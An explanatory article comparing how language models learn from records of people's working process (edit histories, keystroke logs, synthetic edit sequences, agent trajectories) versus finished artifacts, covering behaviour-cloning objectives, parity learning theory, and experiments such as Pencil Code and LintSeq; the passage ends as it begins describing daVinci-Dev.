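# What AI models learn from recordings of people working, compared with the finished work

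## What a record of work contains and how a model imitates it

Language models learn by predicting data that people have made. Most of that data consists of finished artifacts, such as published articles or working programs, without the steps that led to them. A model can also learn from a process record, which is a time-ordered log of a person working. It may include edits, keystrokes, mouse actions or screen images. Training a model to reproduce finished artifacts is output imitation, and training it to predict each next step in a process record is process imitation.

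Interest in process imitation comes from a gap in the usual training data. In *Modeling Student Learning with 3.8 Million Program Traces*, Ross, Srivastava and colleagues (2025) note that internet data captures what people produce but not how they produce it. They add that programming tools such as Cursor and GitHub Copilot run inside the software where people write code, so they can log a whole session of work, including failed attempts.

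### One function, five records

Suppose a programmer has to write a function that averages a list of numbers. The first version adds up the numbers and divides by how many there are. The programmer tests it on an empty list and the test fails, because the function divides by zero. So the programmer adds a guard, two lines that deal with the empty list before the division happens. At first the guard returns `None`, Python's way of marking "no value". A few seconds later the programmer changes this to `0`. The test passes, and the file looks like this:

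```python
def average(xs):
    if not xs:
        return 0
    return sum(xs) / len(xs)
```

These four lines are the finished artifact. How much else survives depends on what kind of record someone kept.

| Record | What it holds of the task | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Final code | The four lines | The order of writing, the failed test, the `None` |
| Commit (a snapshot saved to a version control system such as Git) | The four lines and a short message; the guard as a separate change, if the programmer committed twice | The failed test, the `None` |
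| Edit history | Successive versions of the file, perhaps including the one with `None` | The failed test, unless the tool also logs test runs |
| Keystroke log | Every character typed or deleted, with times | The error message and whatever else was on the screen |
| Screen recording | The file, the error message and anything else in view | The exact keys and clicks |

Commits leave out many of the changes programmers make. In *Is It Dangerous to Use Version Control Histories to Study Source Code Evolution?*, Negara, Vakilian and colleagues (2012) used a recorder inside code editors to log 1,652 hours of work by 24 Java programmers. For the 15 programmers whose commits the recorder could follow, 37% of code changes never reached a commit because a later change overwrote them first. Of these overwritten changes, 78% were real changes to the code, like the step from `None` to `0`, rather than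 trivial ones, such as commenting out a line and then restoring it. The sample is small and about half of it was students and interns, so the exact share may differ elsewhere.

An edit history can miss the same step if it saves too rarely. Edwards, Hellas and Leinonen (2024), in *On the Opportunities of Large Language Models for Programming Process Data*, sort records of programming into four levels of detail, from coarsest to finest: submissions and commits, runs and file saves, edits to single lines, and keystrokes. Ross and colleagues' data is at the second level because it stores the program each time a student runs it. Such a record would contain the averaging function before and after the guard, but would contain the `None` only if the programmer ran the code in those few seconds.

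Recording typing in more detail does not capture test runs, either. The editor plugin in *Cracking CodeWhisperer* (2025) logs the start and end of editing, insertions, deletions, copying, pasting, and a file becoming active or inactive, but not test runs. *crowd-code-dataset-1.0*, from the AI research group p(doom), covers more of the work, including terminal use and debugging as well as character-level edits from 25 people.

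Screen recordings have the opposite weakness, because they can miss some of what a person types. In *Learning Next Action Predictors from Human-Computer Interaction*, Shaikh, Teutschbein and colleagues (2026) had a model describe what a person was doing in three ten-minute sessions of computer use. Its descriptions scored 0.60 out of 1 for similarity to human-written ones when it was given only screenshots, and 0.70 when it was also given keyboard and mouse events. The researchers attributed the gain to short bursts of typing, such as a single terminal command, which are easy to miss in a series of images. If nobody logged the keystrokes, developers can use an inverse dynamics model, which infers each action from the screen before and after it.

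None of the five records contains the reason for a step. The programmer may have preferred `0` to `None` because another part of the program adds up the averages and would crash on a `None`, or simply out of habit. Even the immediate goal of an action takes some inference. Gubbi Mohanbabu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Computer Use Behavior Across Multiple Levels of Abstraction*, note that clicking a Save button and pressing Ctrl+S appear in a log as different events, though both save the file. Their labelling system can name the inputs with fixed rules, but it needs a language model to propose the goals. Some developers also have a language model write a rationale for each recorded action afterwards. These rationales, called synthesised reasoning, are guesses about the person's thinking.

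Asking the programmer would help only up to a point. People act on knowledge they cannot fully put into words, which the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi called tacit knowledge. In *Automation's appetite for human traces*, Oderinwale argues that AI developers want process records because experts struggle to explain much of their skill, and the explanations they do give for their decisions are partial reconstructions. In Oderinwale's example, an engineer's program for tracking apartment listings returns nothing and reports no error, because the website has blocked it for making too many requests. Oderinwale expects a model trained only on code to try one fix after another, and a model trained on experts' steps to work out that it should space out its requests. The example is an illustration, not an experiment, and it assumes that experts' judgement shows up in what they do, even if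 they never state it.

In the early 2020s, some people in AI safety similarly proposed that researchers save their document histories, screen recordings and meetings, so that later models could learn to do research the way those researchers did. *AGI-CAST* (Srambical, 2025) released a dataset close to this idea, with 646 hours of screen recordings of four p(doom) members doing research. Single sessions last as long as 12 hours.

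### Behaviour cloning and the two objectives

The basic method for learning from such records is behaviour cloning, which uses supervised learning to predict the demonstrator's action in each situation. Each recording is a list of situations and actions, $(s_1, a_1), \dots, (s_T, a_T)$. The learner is a policy $\pi$, a function that assigns a probability to every possible action in a given situation. In the simplest version, described in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024), training selects the policy that disagrees with the demonstrator on the fewest recorded steps.

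Developers more often use a logarithmic loss, which the survey *Imitation Learning* (2021) gives as

$$\mathcal{L}(\pi) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} \log \pi(a_k \mid s_k),$$

where $N$ is the number of recorded steps and $\pi(a_k \mid s_k)$ is the probability that the policy gives to the action the demonstrator really took. A step to which the policy gave probability 1 adds nothing to the sum. A probability of 0.5 adds about 0.7, and a probability of 0.01 adds about 4.6. Minimising the loss therefore means finding the policy under which the recorded actions were most probable.

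This formula doesn't measure whether an action was good. Foster and colleagues stress that their "expert" can be any policy, including a suboptimal one. A policy that perfectly clones a careless programmer will therefore be careless too. Cloning is also prone to compounding error, in which one wrong step leads to situations absent from the training data, where further mistakes are more likely.

Output imitation and process imitation both fit this mould. Output imitation maximises

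$$\log p(y \mid x).$$

Here $x$ is the task ("write a function that averages a list"), $y$ is the finished artifact, and $p(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model assigns to $y$ when it has $x$ as input. Training adjusts the model to raise this quantity on average over many pairs of $x$ and $y$. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, so if $y$ consists of the tokens $y_1, \dots, y_n$, the objective splits into

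$$\log p(y \mid x) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p(y_i \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{i-1}).$$

So output imitation has steps too, and one can treat it as behaviour cloning in which each action is the next token. But the steps follow the order in which people read the text. In the averaging function, the guard comes before the division, so the model learns to write the guard first, even though the programmer added it last, after a failure.

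Process imitation maximises

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(a_t \mid x, s_1, a_1, \dots, s_t).$$

The index $t$ numbers the steps, and $T$ is the total number of steps. The symbol $s_t$ is what the record shows just before step $t$, such as the file and any test output, and $a_t$ is what the person then did. At a coarse level, the averaging task has five actions: write the first version, run the test, add the guard with `None`, change `None` to `0`, and run the test again. If the model gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.6, 0.8, 0.1 and 0.9, the logarithms sum to about −3.8, and the change to `0` alone accounts for −2.3. Steps to which the model gives low probability contribute most to the objective, whether they reflect skill or a whim.

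Here the model conditions on the whole history, while the survey's formula uses only the current situation. The difference matters when the current situation is incomplete. For example, after the programmer clears the terminal, nothing in the file shows that a test failed, but the history still records it.

The logarithm of the probability of the entire record is the sum above plus a second sum, $\sum_t \log p(s_t \mid x, s_1, a_1, \dots, a_{t-1})$, which covers how the computer responded. Process imitation drops this second sum, so the model reads the error message but does not have to predict it. Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding by Reconstruction*, train this way on simulated programming sessions, excluding the responses of software tools from the loss so that the model does not just memorise them. In a record that contains only successive versions of a program, like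 Ross and colleagues', the distinction between actions and responses disappears, because predicting the next version amounts to predicting the edit.

Whoever prepares the data decides what counts as one action. The five actions above would become well over a hundred if each keystroke counted as one. Edwards and colleagues wanted language models to give students feedback on how they worked, and found raw keystrokes too detailed for this. They kept the first and last versions of each program, plus the version just before every pause of five minutes or more.

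### Whose steps are they?

The training objective for imitating a process has the same form no matter who or what took the steps. *From Patches to Trajectories* (2026) trains software agents by maximising the log-probability of each response given everything before it, and an AI system produced those responses. A claim that a model learned "from the process" can therefore refer to any of four quite different kinds of data.

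In a **recorded process**, software logs a person's steps as they happen. Ross and colleagues' 3.8 million traces, for example, come from Pencil Code, a free website where students learn to program, and cover 2015 to 2024. Each trace contains a student identifier, a title such as "snowman", and the programs the student ran, in order.

In a **reconstructed process**, a person did the work, but someone inferred the steps afterwards from partial evidence. The largest dataset in *daVinci-Dev* (2026), at 68.6 billion tokens, starts from pull requests, which are code changes that programmers submit for review. The researchers placed the relevant files first, as if the programmer had just found and read them, and then the commits in chronological order. They counted a file as relevant if the programmer ended up changing it, so the programmer in the reconstruction never opens a wrong file. A language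 model wrote a summary and expanded terse commit messages such as "fix". *Kimi-Dev* (2025) stays closer to the evidence, pairing each commit message with its code change in the original sequence.

**Synthetic process.** An algorithm, not a person, generates the steps from a finished artifact. *Training Language Models on Synthetic Edit Sequences Improves Code Synthesis* (Piterbarg, Pinto and Fergus, 2024) introduced LintSeq, which deletes a random line from a program and runs a linter, a tool that checks code for errors. It then removes any other lines that the deletion broke and repeats until nothing remains. Reversing the deletions gives a sequence of insertions that builds the program. For the averaging function, this sequence could insert either the division or the guard first, depending on chance. It could never insert the `None` line, because that line is not in the final file.

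Zeng and colleagues' data also belongs here, despite the word "reconstruction" in their title. They had a language model invent the planning and reasoning behind some 300,000 finished code repositories, then replaced the simulated code with the real files.

An **agent trajectory** is the log of an AI agent's own messages, actions and observations on a task. *daVinci-Dev* includes 3.1 billion tokens of these logs, from an agent that worked in real software environments and ran real tests. Unlike the reconstructed pull requests, the logs contain real feedback, but they record the agent's habits rather than a person's. When Gubbi Mohanbabu and colleagues compared agents with people on the same computer tasks, the agents did less correcting, help-seeking and recovering than the people.

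A single recording can mix these sources. Many programmers now work with AI agents in the same editor, and in a log that does not separate the two, an agent's edits would look like a person's. For this reason, the second version of p(doom)'s recorder, *crowd code*, separately labels the user's actions, agents' edits and outside changes such as Git operations.

### Imitating a step and rewarding it

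Process imitation is easy to confuse with process feedback, in which a model takes its own steps and a judge marks them as right or wrong. In the standard comparison, *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) trained models on grade-school maths problems. For process feedback, annotators read model-written solutions and marked the first step with a major mistake. The researchers used these labels to train a reward model, which scores each new step. For outcome-based reinforcement learning, which rewards only the final result, they had a model write many solutions and trained on those with the right final answer.

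The methods treat the guard that returned `None` differently. Process imitation makes a model more likely to write the guard, because the programmer did. Under process feedback, the effect depends on whether the judge considers returning `None` a mistake. Outcome-based reinforcement learning gives the same reward whether or not the model wrote the guard along the way, provided the final test passes.

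Uesato and colleagues also apply the label "process-based" to training on worked solutions written by people. Models trained this way got 22.3% of final answers wrong, against 23.5% for models trained by outcome-based reinforcement learning without worked solutions. The difference in reasoning was larger. Among problems with a correct final answer, 11.4% of solutions from the models trained on worked solutions contained a faulty step, against 19.8% for the outcome-trained models. These last two figures are noisy, and their ranges overlap after allowing for disagreement between raters. The result also hardly counts as evidence for process imitation, because a worked solution is a tidy explanation without the false starts, which makes it closer to a finished artifact that includes its working.

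Reinforcement learning can also be used to train a model to imitate. Shaikh and colleagues use it to reward their model according to how closely its prediction matches what the person did next. Developers routinely combine imitation with reinforcement learning. *daVinci-Dev* describes the dominant recipe for coding agents as supervised training on selected trajectories, followed by reinforcement learning on the results of running the code. It is therefore hard to tell from a finished agent's behaviour what imitation contributed. Finding out requires experiments that change the training data and hold the rest fixed.

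## Why seeing the steps can make a task easier to learn

The cleanest experiments of this kind use artificial tasks, because there researchers can show a model every step of a computation or only its result. A standard example is parity. The parity of a string of bits is 1 if the string contains an odd number of ones, and 0 otherwise. For the bits 1, 0, 1, 1, 0 the answer is 1, because there are three ones. Someone working from left to right could also write down the parity so far after each bit:

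| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bit | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Running parity | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The task gets hard when only some positions count and the learner doesn't know which. Suppose positions 1, 3 and 4 count. The running parities above stay the same, because the other two positions both hold a 0. Of the 32 possible sets of positions, 16 fit the answer, but only four fit the running parities. Starting from 0, the value flips at positions 1, 3 and 4, so these must count, but positions 2 and 5 might or might not. A second string, 0, 1, 0, 0, 1, shows that they don't, because its running parities are all 0. A learner that saw only the two answers would still have eight sets to choose from.

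More examples would soon narrow down the eight, but longer strings are harder. If 16 of 32 positions count, there are about 600 million possible sets. Neural networks search among them by gradient descent, which adjusts the model little by little in whatever direction reduces its error. This works when a slightly better guess makes slightly better predictions, but in parity a guess with 15 of the 16 positions right agrees with the true answer on exactly half of all strings, the same as a guess with none right. With the running parities, the learner can decide whether each of the 32 positions counts separately, instead of choosing among 600 million sets. For example, position 7 counts if the running parity flips whenever bit 7 is 1.

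Gradient descent has this weakness, but not every learner does. Each example gives a linear equation about which positions count, and a program that solves such equations could find those positions from slightly more than 32 answers, without seeing any steps.

### The proofs and what they assume

Wies, Levine and Shashua (2022), in *Sub-Task Decomposition Enables Learning in Sequence to Sequence Tasks*, studied the parity task with steps that form a tree instead of a running total. The first steps give the parities of pairs of relevant bits, the next give the parities of pairs of those results, and so on up to the answer, so each step depends on only two earlier values. They proved that a simple recurrent network, which reads a sequence one item at a time, can learn the task from examples with these steps, using a number of training updates that grows only polynomially with the number of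 bits. Without the steps, the network does hardly better than guessing unless the number of updates grows exponentially. The result without steps holds only for full gradient descent, which computes every update from all the data. The more common stochastic version can learn parities efficiently from a specially constructed starting point.

During training the network reads the correct earlier steps, but afterwards it has to rely on the steps it writes itself. Wies and colleagues showed that the chance of a wrong final answer is at most the sum of the chances of a mistake at each step. They also trained a Transformer, the architecture behind most language models, on the same task. With 32 bits and no steps, it learned nothing in more than two million updates, but it learned the task easily when trained with the steps.

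The result extends beyond parity to any computation that runs in polynomial time. Such a computation can be broken into simple logic gates with few inputs each, and Wies and colleagues proved that the recurrent network can learn it if the training data includes the output of every gate. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, some of these computations cannot be learned by any efficient algorithm from inputs and answers alone, so the equation-solving trick would not help with them.

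Joshi, Vardi and colleagues later studied how many examples a learner needs, in *A Theory of Learning with Autoregressive Chain of Thought* (2025). They treat a model as a single rule that reads everything written so far and produces the next token. The model applies this rule $T$ times, and the last token is the answer. They measure how rich the set of possible rules is by its VC dimension $d$, the largest number of inputs that the rules can label in every possible way.

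Their argument counts the situations in which the rule may have had to act. In $m$ examples with all steps visible, there are $mT$ of these, and the learner knows every one. If only the answers are visible and each token is a bit, every input could have continued in up to about $2^T$ ways, which makes $m2^T$ situations. On $k$ situations, a set of rules with VC dimension $d$ can behave in at most about $k^d$ different ways. The logarithm of the number of behaviours to choose between is then roughly

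$$d\log(mT) \text{ with steps}, \qquad d\log(m2^T) \text{ without}.$$

The number of examples needed grows with these logarithms, so it depends on $\log T$ when the learner sees the steps and on $T$ when it sees only the answers. For a chain of 1,000 steps, those factors are about 10 and 1,000. Both results are upper bounds, but Joshi and colleagues also constructed sets of rules for which learning from answers alone requires a number of examples proportional to $dT$.

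*Sample Complexity of Autoregressive Reasoning* (Hanneke, Mehalel and Moran, 2026) removed the remaining $\log T$, so with visible steps the number of examples does not depend on the length of the chain. With answers only, it can grow at practically any rate from constant to linear, depending on the set of rules. The method in the paper's proof uses more examples than necessary. *Optimal Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought Learning via Bagging* (Altabaa, Lafferty and Montasser, 2026) gives a simple method that needs as few examples as possible when the tokens are bits. It trains several predictors on random resamples of the data and chooses each token by a vote among them.

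Seeing the steps doesn't always reduce the number of examples a learner needs. If the set of possible rules is finite, a number of examples that grows with the logarithm of the set's size is enough with or without the steps. The reduction in computation may matter more, and Joshi and colleagues call it perhaps the biggest advantage of training on steps. For example, they study a rule that compares a weighted sum of the most recent bits with a threshold. A learner that sees the steps can find the weights by linear programming, a standard and fast method. Under an assumption that follows from standard cryptography, no algorithm can learn the task in polynomial time without the steps.

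All of these proofs compare a full chain of steps with a single final token, which contains much less information than a finished artifact. The final version of the averaging function is one of countless possible outputs, and its lines already show much of how the calculation works. The parity result is therefore an overestimate of how much more a model would gain from a process record than from the finished program. A fairer test would compare the steps people normally publish with the steps they normally delete.

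### Experiments with steps from algorithms

The early experiments compared training with the steps to training without them. In *Chain of Thought Imitation with Procedure Cloning* (Yang, Abbeel and colleagues, 2022), the demonstrator was an algorithm that solves a maze by searching outward from the start until it reaches the goal, then tracing the route back. Behaviour cloning trained a network to predict the next move directly from the map. Procedure cloning trained it to predict a snapshot of the search after each expansion, and then the move. On mazes absent from the training data, procedure cloning reached the goal 100% of the time and behaviour cloning 0%, although behaviour cloning almost always succeeded on the mazes it had trained on.

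Another comparison by Yang and colleagues helps explain the gap. They gave a different network the same snapshots but had it predict them as a side task, separately from the move. This helped in the smaller mazes but not in the larger ones, so having the extra data was not enough. The network had to use the steps to work out the move, which also gave it more computation before each move.

The gains were smaller on a task in which two simulated robot arms sweep particles into bowls. The only recorded step was the point the arms were heading for, and 83.9% of particles ended up in the bowls, compared with 78.2% for the best earlier method. In a set of simple video games, the demonstrator planned by trying out many sequences of moves in a simulator. The complete search was too convoluted to encode, so Yang and colleagues kept only the best plan it had found and discarded everything that led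 nowhere. Procedure cloning still did better than behaviour cloning in every game, so even a partial record can help. *Thought Cloning* (2023) likewise improved on behaviour cloning in a simulated grid world by training agents on thoughts as well as actions, and those thoughts were also synthetic.

*Stream of Search (SoS)* (Gandhi, Lee and colleagues, 2024) uses data that includes the dead ends in a search. The task is the game Countdown, in which a player combines four numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. A direct way to make 18 from 74, 24, 36 and 44 is 74 + 24 = 98, 36 + 44 = 80 and 98 − 80 = 18. One search in the data starts with 74 − 44 = 30, tries four other opening moves, then returns to the first and continues with 36 − 24 = 12. It tries more than twenty other combinations before returning to this point and finding 30 − 12 = 18.

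The researchers trained two 250-million-parameter language models from scratch on 500,000 problems, using the same number of updates for each. One learned from searches produced by 12 hand-written strategies, and only 57% of those searches reached the target. The other learned from a direct, correct solution to every problem. On new problems, the model trained on searches solved 51.27%, compared with 25.73% for the model trained on direct solutions.

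The comparison somewhat favors the model trained on searches. Searches are longer than solutions, so it processed more text in the same number of updates. It could also try many combinations on each test problem, because a problem counted as solved if a correct path appeared anywhere in the output. Trying many combinations is arguably the skill the researchers wanted to teach, but the model didn't necessarily get better at picking the right step.

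Gandhi and colleagues then trained the model further on its own results, favouring correct answers. The improved models solved about 4% of a set of problems that none of the 12 strategies had solved, so imitation had not limited them to what those strategies could do. The length of the searches was a bigger obstacle, since a single search can run to 60,000 tokens with five numbers instead of four. *Learning to Better Search with Language Models via Guided Reinforced Self-Training* (2024) points out that full searches can exceed the amount of text a model can process at once, and that using shorter searches instead somewhat reduces performance.

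*Physics of Language Models* (Ye, Xu and colleagues, 2024) compared two models trained on the same amount of text, one on error-free solutions to school maths problems and the other on solutions with mistakes added. A program generated the problems, in which many quantities depend on one another, and the solutions, which compute one quantity per sentence. In the solutions with mistakes, each sentence had a 50% chance of being preceded by an error, which named a quantity that could not yet be computed and was followed at once by a marker meaning "go back". On problems longer than any in training, the model trained on error-free solutions reached 78% accuracy and the model trained on mistakes reached 94%, even though the second model saw fewer problems.

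A second chance alone doesn't explain the improvement. Ye and colleagues gave a model trained on error-free solutions a detector that recognised mistakes with 99% accuracy, and let the model rewrite the sentence when the detector found one. The model's accuracy rose only from 78% to 80%. The improvement also didn't come from learning to make mistakes and then fix them. With $p = 0.2$, the model trained on solutions with mistakes and corrections went back fewer than 0.3 times per problem. Ye and colleagues explain that each step in its training data still had an 80% chance of containing no inserted mistake, so training still favoured correct steps.

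The timing mattered too. When a model had already trained on error-free solutions, fine-tuning it on mistakes with LoRA, a common method that saves compute by changing only a small number of parameters, brought little or no improvement. Full fine-tuning worked, but it took at least as much compute as training on the mistakes from the beginning. This is a problem for anyone with process records, which are scarce next to ordinary text and so are most naturally used for fine-tuning.

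Ye and colleagues also tried cruder mistakes, which are more like the messiness of a human record. They inserted a quantity from later in the solution as a "mistake", whether or not it could already be computed, so some of the steps that the solution took back were valid. The table gives the average accuracy over all their tests, where error-free training scored 91.8%.

| Inserted mistakes | $p = 0.1$ | $p = 0.2$ | $p = 0.5$ |
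|---|---|---|---|
| Real | 94.9% | 96.2% | 97.5% |
| Crude | 95.5% | 95.1% | 74.6% |

A moderate number of false corrections helped. Ye and colleagues think these corrections teach the model not to skip ahead. But at the highest rate, false corrections ruined the model's performance, while real mistakes at the same rate gave the best result.

### From algorithms to people

Unlike Ross and colleagues' student histories, the data in these experiments did not record a person working. Hanneke and colleagues introduce their theory by describing a student who watches a master mathematician's false starts and abandoned approaches. But their theorem doesn't cover false starts in the ordinary sense. It applies when one fixed rule produces exactly one chain for each input, without noise, so a master given the same problem twice would have to make the same false starts both times.

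The theory applies to recordings of people only if each step follows from a few things that are also in the record. In the parity task, the benefit shrinks quickly as the recorded steps get further apart. If the record gives the running parity after every fifth bit, the learner has to choose among 32 sets for each stretch, but if it gives the parity only after every thirtieth bit, there are more than a billion. The guarantee that Wies and colleagues proved weakens in the same way, because the resources needed for learning grow exponentially with the number of earlier values each step depends on. Finer logging fills some of the gaps between recorded steps, but not the ones where the work happens in someone's head. For example, even a perfect keystroke log has a long gap when a programmer stares at the screen for ten minutes and then types the right fix.

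Random noise is less of a problem. If one in ten of the recorded running parities is wrong, the change from one value to the next is still right 82% of the time, so a few dozen examples would usually show whether a position counts. But people's mistakes are often not random. If most programmers forget to handle an empty list at first, a model that imitates them well will forget too. It could still learn to notice the failure and recover, but that is a different benefit from the one Ye and colleagues measured. The mistakes in their study were also crude. In a real log, which leaves out why someone deleted a line, a correction looks the same as a change of taste.

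The steps also have to follow a reasonably stable rule. Joshi and colleagues note that if a different rule governs each step, the number of examples needed grows in proportion to the length of the chain, even when all the steps are visible. People differ in their habits, and one person may work differently at different times of day. A model can allow for this only if the record contains some sign of the difference. Even then, some steps may be nearly unpredictable. Nobody could have foreseen that the programmer would type `None` and change it to `0` a few seconds later, although the finished function is easy to guess. Hanneke and colleagues raise the possibility that the next symbol is hard to predict while the final answer is easy. In such cases, imitating the steps makes the task harder.

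None of these results cover idle steps, such as checking email halfway through a bug fix. The dead ends in Countdown are at least attempts at the problem, whereas checking email teaches a model nothing about the bug, takes up space in its context and adds actions that it must try to predict. Developers can cut these steps, much as Yang and colleagues cut their game searches down to the best plan. But someone has to decide which steps mattered, and a careless cut could remove a false start that explains the fix.

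Finally, the model has to take the steps itself when people use it. In the proofs, it writes out the whole chain before the answer. If developers train a model on process records but then have it write the finished program without the steps, these results give no reason to expect an improvement. The model also needs the same feedback the recorded person had. A programmer who added the guard after a failed test was responding to an error message, which a model can't see unless it can run the test.

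## Learning to program from edit histories

Researchers have come closest to a fair test of process imitation with human data in programming, because software can save every version of a program and anyone can run the result. In the most direct test so far, Ross and colleagues trained some language models on the full histories of students' programs and others on only the final versions.

### The Pencil Code experiment

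Ross and colleagues continued training a pretrained language model on data from Pencil Code in several ways. They trained the history model on every version of a program that a student ran, in order, and the last-program model on only the final version. They trained the synthetic model on invented histories that build up the final version by adding lines.

A history contains more text than its last program, so the history model could perform better just because it trains on more text. To rule this out, Ross and colleagues also trained versions of the history and synthetic models on fewer histories, matching the number of tokens in the last-program data. If anything, this control favours the last-program model, which sees more projects in the same amount of text.

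Every model also learned an embedding for each student, a list of 768 numbers that the model reads before the student's programs. Training adjusts these numbers to make that student's work easier to predict.

For testing, Ross and colleagues set aside 2% of the students, 2% of the project titles and a fifth of the remaining data. This gave them four kinds of test case: a student and a title that had each appeared in training but not together, a new student, a new title, and a new student with a new title. In each case the model received a student and a title and wrote a program. The researchers compared this program with the student's real last program using BLEU, a score from 0 to 1 based on the sequences of one to four tokens that the two share.

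BLEU measures how closely a model's output resembles the student's code, so a model that reproduces a student's bug scores higher than one that fixes it. The study therefore mainly tests how well models predict what students write, and only indirectly whether the models write good code.

The table gives the scores for a model with 1 billion parameters, with standard errors. Both columns use the same number of training tokens.

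| Test | Last programs only | Full histories |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar student, familiar title | 0.262 ± 0.013 | 0.284 ± 0.013 |
| New student, familiar title | 0.246 ± 0.013 | 0.276 ± 0.013 |
| Familiar student, new title | 0.042 ± 0.005 | 0.059 ± 0.006 |

The history model scores slightly higher in every row. If the errors in the two columns are independent, the difference of 0.022 in the first row has a standard error of about 0.018, so it could easily be chance. The difference is about 1.6 standard errors in the second row and just over two in the last, but both scores in the last row are so low that neither model could predict much of what the student would write. Comparing the models title by title might give a clearer answer, because both were tested on the same assignments.

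With GPT-2, a much smaller model of 124 million parameters, the history model and the last-program model produced final programs that were about equally close to the students'. Ross and colleagues suggest that the advantage of histories grows with scale. That may be right, but two models from different families are weak evidence for a trend.

The small history model did produce more varied programs than the last-program and synthetic models. Ross and colleagues had it write 20 programs for each student and title, and these resembled one another less than the other models' programs did. The difference remained when the amount of text was equal.

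Training on edit histories made a clearer difference to how well the models predicted how students worked. One measure was goal backtracking, the share of a student's edits that take the program further from its final version. The amount of backtracking in the model's generated histories correlated with the amount in the real ones. The correlation was slightly weaker for new students and stronger for assignments that were common in the training data. The synthetic model matched students only in the number of small additions, the only kind of edit in its training data.

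Goal backtracking misses some false starts. The programmer in the averaging example added a guard that returned `None`. Only one word of the guard was wrong, so the edit brought the file closer to its final version, and the measure would count it as progress.

Ross and colleagues also studied the models with probes, which are small models trained to predict a property from another model's internal numbers. They used the embeddings of 2,000 students to predict each student's average habits, such as how often the student backtracked or wrote comments. The history model's embeddings gave better predictions than the last-program model's for every property except the year the student was active. This included properties of the programs themselves, such as how often a particular keyword appeared. However, this comparison used the history model trained on all the data, so some of the gain may come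 from the extra text.

Other probes used a partial history to predict what the student would do next, including how many more attempts they would make and whether they would backtrack. Knowing who the student was improved most of these predictions, but not the prediction of whether the final program would run. For a student the model had never seen, one history was enough to fit a useful embedding, and the improvement levelled off after about four histories. A tutor could use such predictions to step in early, but they also raise privacy concerns for students.

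The best evidence for the value of real steps comes from a test of error recovery. Ross and colleagues asked the models to complete histories that had just reached a program that would not run, for example because it used an undefined colour called "babyblue". In 60% to 64% of cases, the history model reached a program that ran, compared with 39% to 45% for the synthetic model.

The synthetic model could only add lines, so it could not remove a faulty one. Ross and colleagues therefore trained another model on invented edits that could add or delete any lines anywhere. It did hardly better, at 40% to 41%. They think this is because random edits are equally likely to change any line, while students make mistakes in particular places, such as function definitions. If so, the history model had learned something about where beginners go wrong that random edits don't show.

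Success in this test only meant that the program ran without an error, so a model could succeed by deleting the part of a drawing that caused the error. The test also left out the last-program model, so it compares real steps only with invented ones, not with output imitation. Ross and colleagues raised the history model's success rate further by replacing the student's embedding with that of a "strong student", one with many histories and little backtracking, but the repaired programs then looked less like what the real student went on to write.

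### Steps that nobody took

The synthetic histories in this study followed the approach of LintSeq, the 2024 method of Piterbarg and colleagues for turning finished programs into sequences of edits. Consider a version of the averaging function that stores the sum before dividing it:

```python
def average(xs):
    total = sum(xs)
    return total / len(xs)
```

LintSeq works backwards from this file:

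1. Delete a random line, for example the one that defines `total`.
2. Run the linter, which reports that the last line now uses an undefined variable.
3. Remove that line too and run the linter again. The function now has no body, so the `def` line also has to go.
4. Repeat from the first step until the file is empty, which in this case it already is.
5. Reverse the sequence of files, and use `diff`, a standard tool that lists the lines in which two files differ, to turn each change into an edit.

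Here the result is a single edit that inserts all three lines. If the algorithm had begun by deleting the `return` line, the other two lines would have passed the linter, and there would have been two edits. So lines that fail the linter without each other stay in the same edit, and the rest of the grouping is random. A model trained on these sequences writes a program as a series of insertions, which a simple script applies in order.

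Piterbarg and colleagues started from about 88,900 instructions paired with Python programs and generated five sequences of edits for each. They fine-tuned two copies of each of six models, one on the original programs and the other on the edits, for the same number of updates. On HumanEval, a benchmark of short programming problems, their model with 150 million parameters solved 9.1% of problems on the first attempt after training on whole programs and 12.8% after training on edits. The standard errors are more than 2 points each, so the difference is uncertain. Within ten attempts, the two copies solved 13.5% and 20.6%, with standard errors of about 1 point or less.

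For four larger models, of 2.6 to 14 billion parameters, the average improvement in first attempts ranged from 1.1 to 4.3 points across four benchmarks. The advantage grew when the models had more attempts, even after Piterbarg and colleagues accounted for the extra computation that edits require. Training on edits seems to have helped partly by making the attempts more varied, as training on histories did in the Pencil Code study.

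To find out whether the linter mattered, Piterbarg and colleagues also deleted random sets of lines without checking what broke. The resulting sequences had about the same number of edits and tokens as those made with the linter, but training on them lowered the 150-million-parameter model's HumanEval score from 6.4% to 4.5% and a 400-million-parameter model's from 8.4% to 6.0%. All these scores are low because this test used more random sampling. The order of the steps therefore has to follow the structure of the program. The benefit did not come from tidier code, since on HumanEval, models trained with LintSeq produced programs with linter errors more often than models trained on whole programs, even though more of their programs passed the tests.

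No person took any of these steps, and the sequences contain no information about a program beyond its final text and the rules of the language. The gain must come from presenting the program in smaller pieces and in an order that follows its dependencies. Some of it may come from showing each program in five different arrangements. Algorithms also produced the searches in *Stream of Search*, and training on them also helped.

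If a model trained on real edit histories beats one trained on finished programs, the reason may be that it learned to build code in stages, which it could also have learned from LintSeq's invented edits, which take little effort to produce. To show that people's own decisions add something, an experiment has to compare real steps with invented ones, as Ross and colleagues did. Their results suggest that real steps are most useful for repairing broken programs, which makes sense because only real histories contain the mistakes people make. Piterbarg and colleagues acknowledge that a model trained only on their LintSeq sequences can't delete anything, and they propose adding human edits to the training data.

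It is still unclear how much training on real editing steps helps a model write a correct program from scratch. The students on Pencil Code were beginners, and Ross and colleagues measured how closely the model's output resembled their work. Neither that study nor the LintSeq paper tests whether training on skilled programmers' edits produces code that passes its tests more often than training on LintSeq's edits.

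### Workflows rebuilt from pull requests

Skilled programmers' edit histories are scarce, but their pull requests are public and number in the hundreds of millions. *daVinci-Dev* reconstructs the programming process from up to 10 million of them, using only pull requests that a project had accepted and excluding those made by bots.

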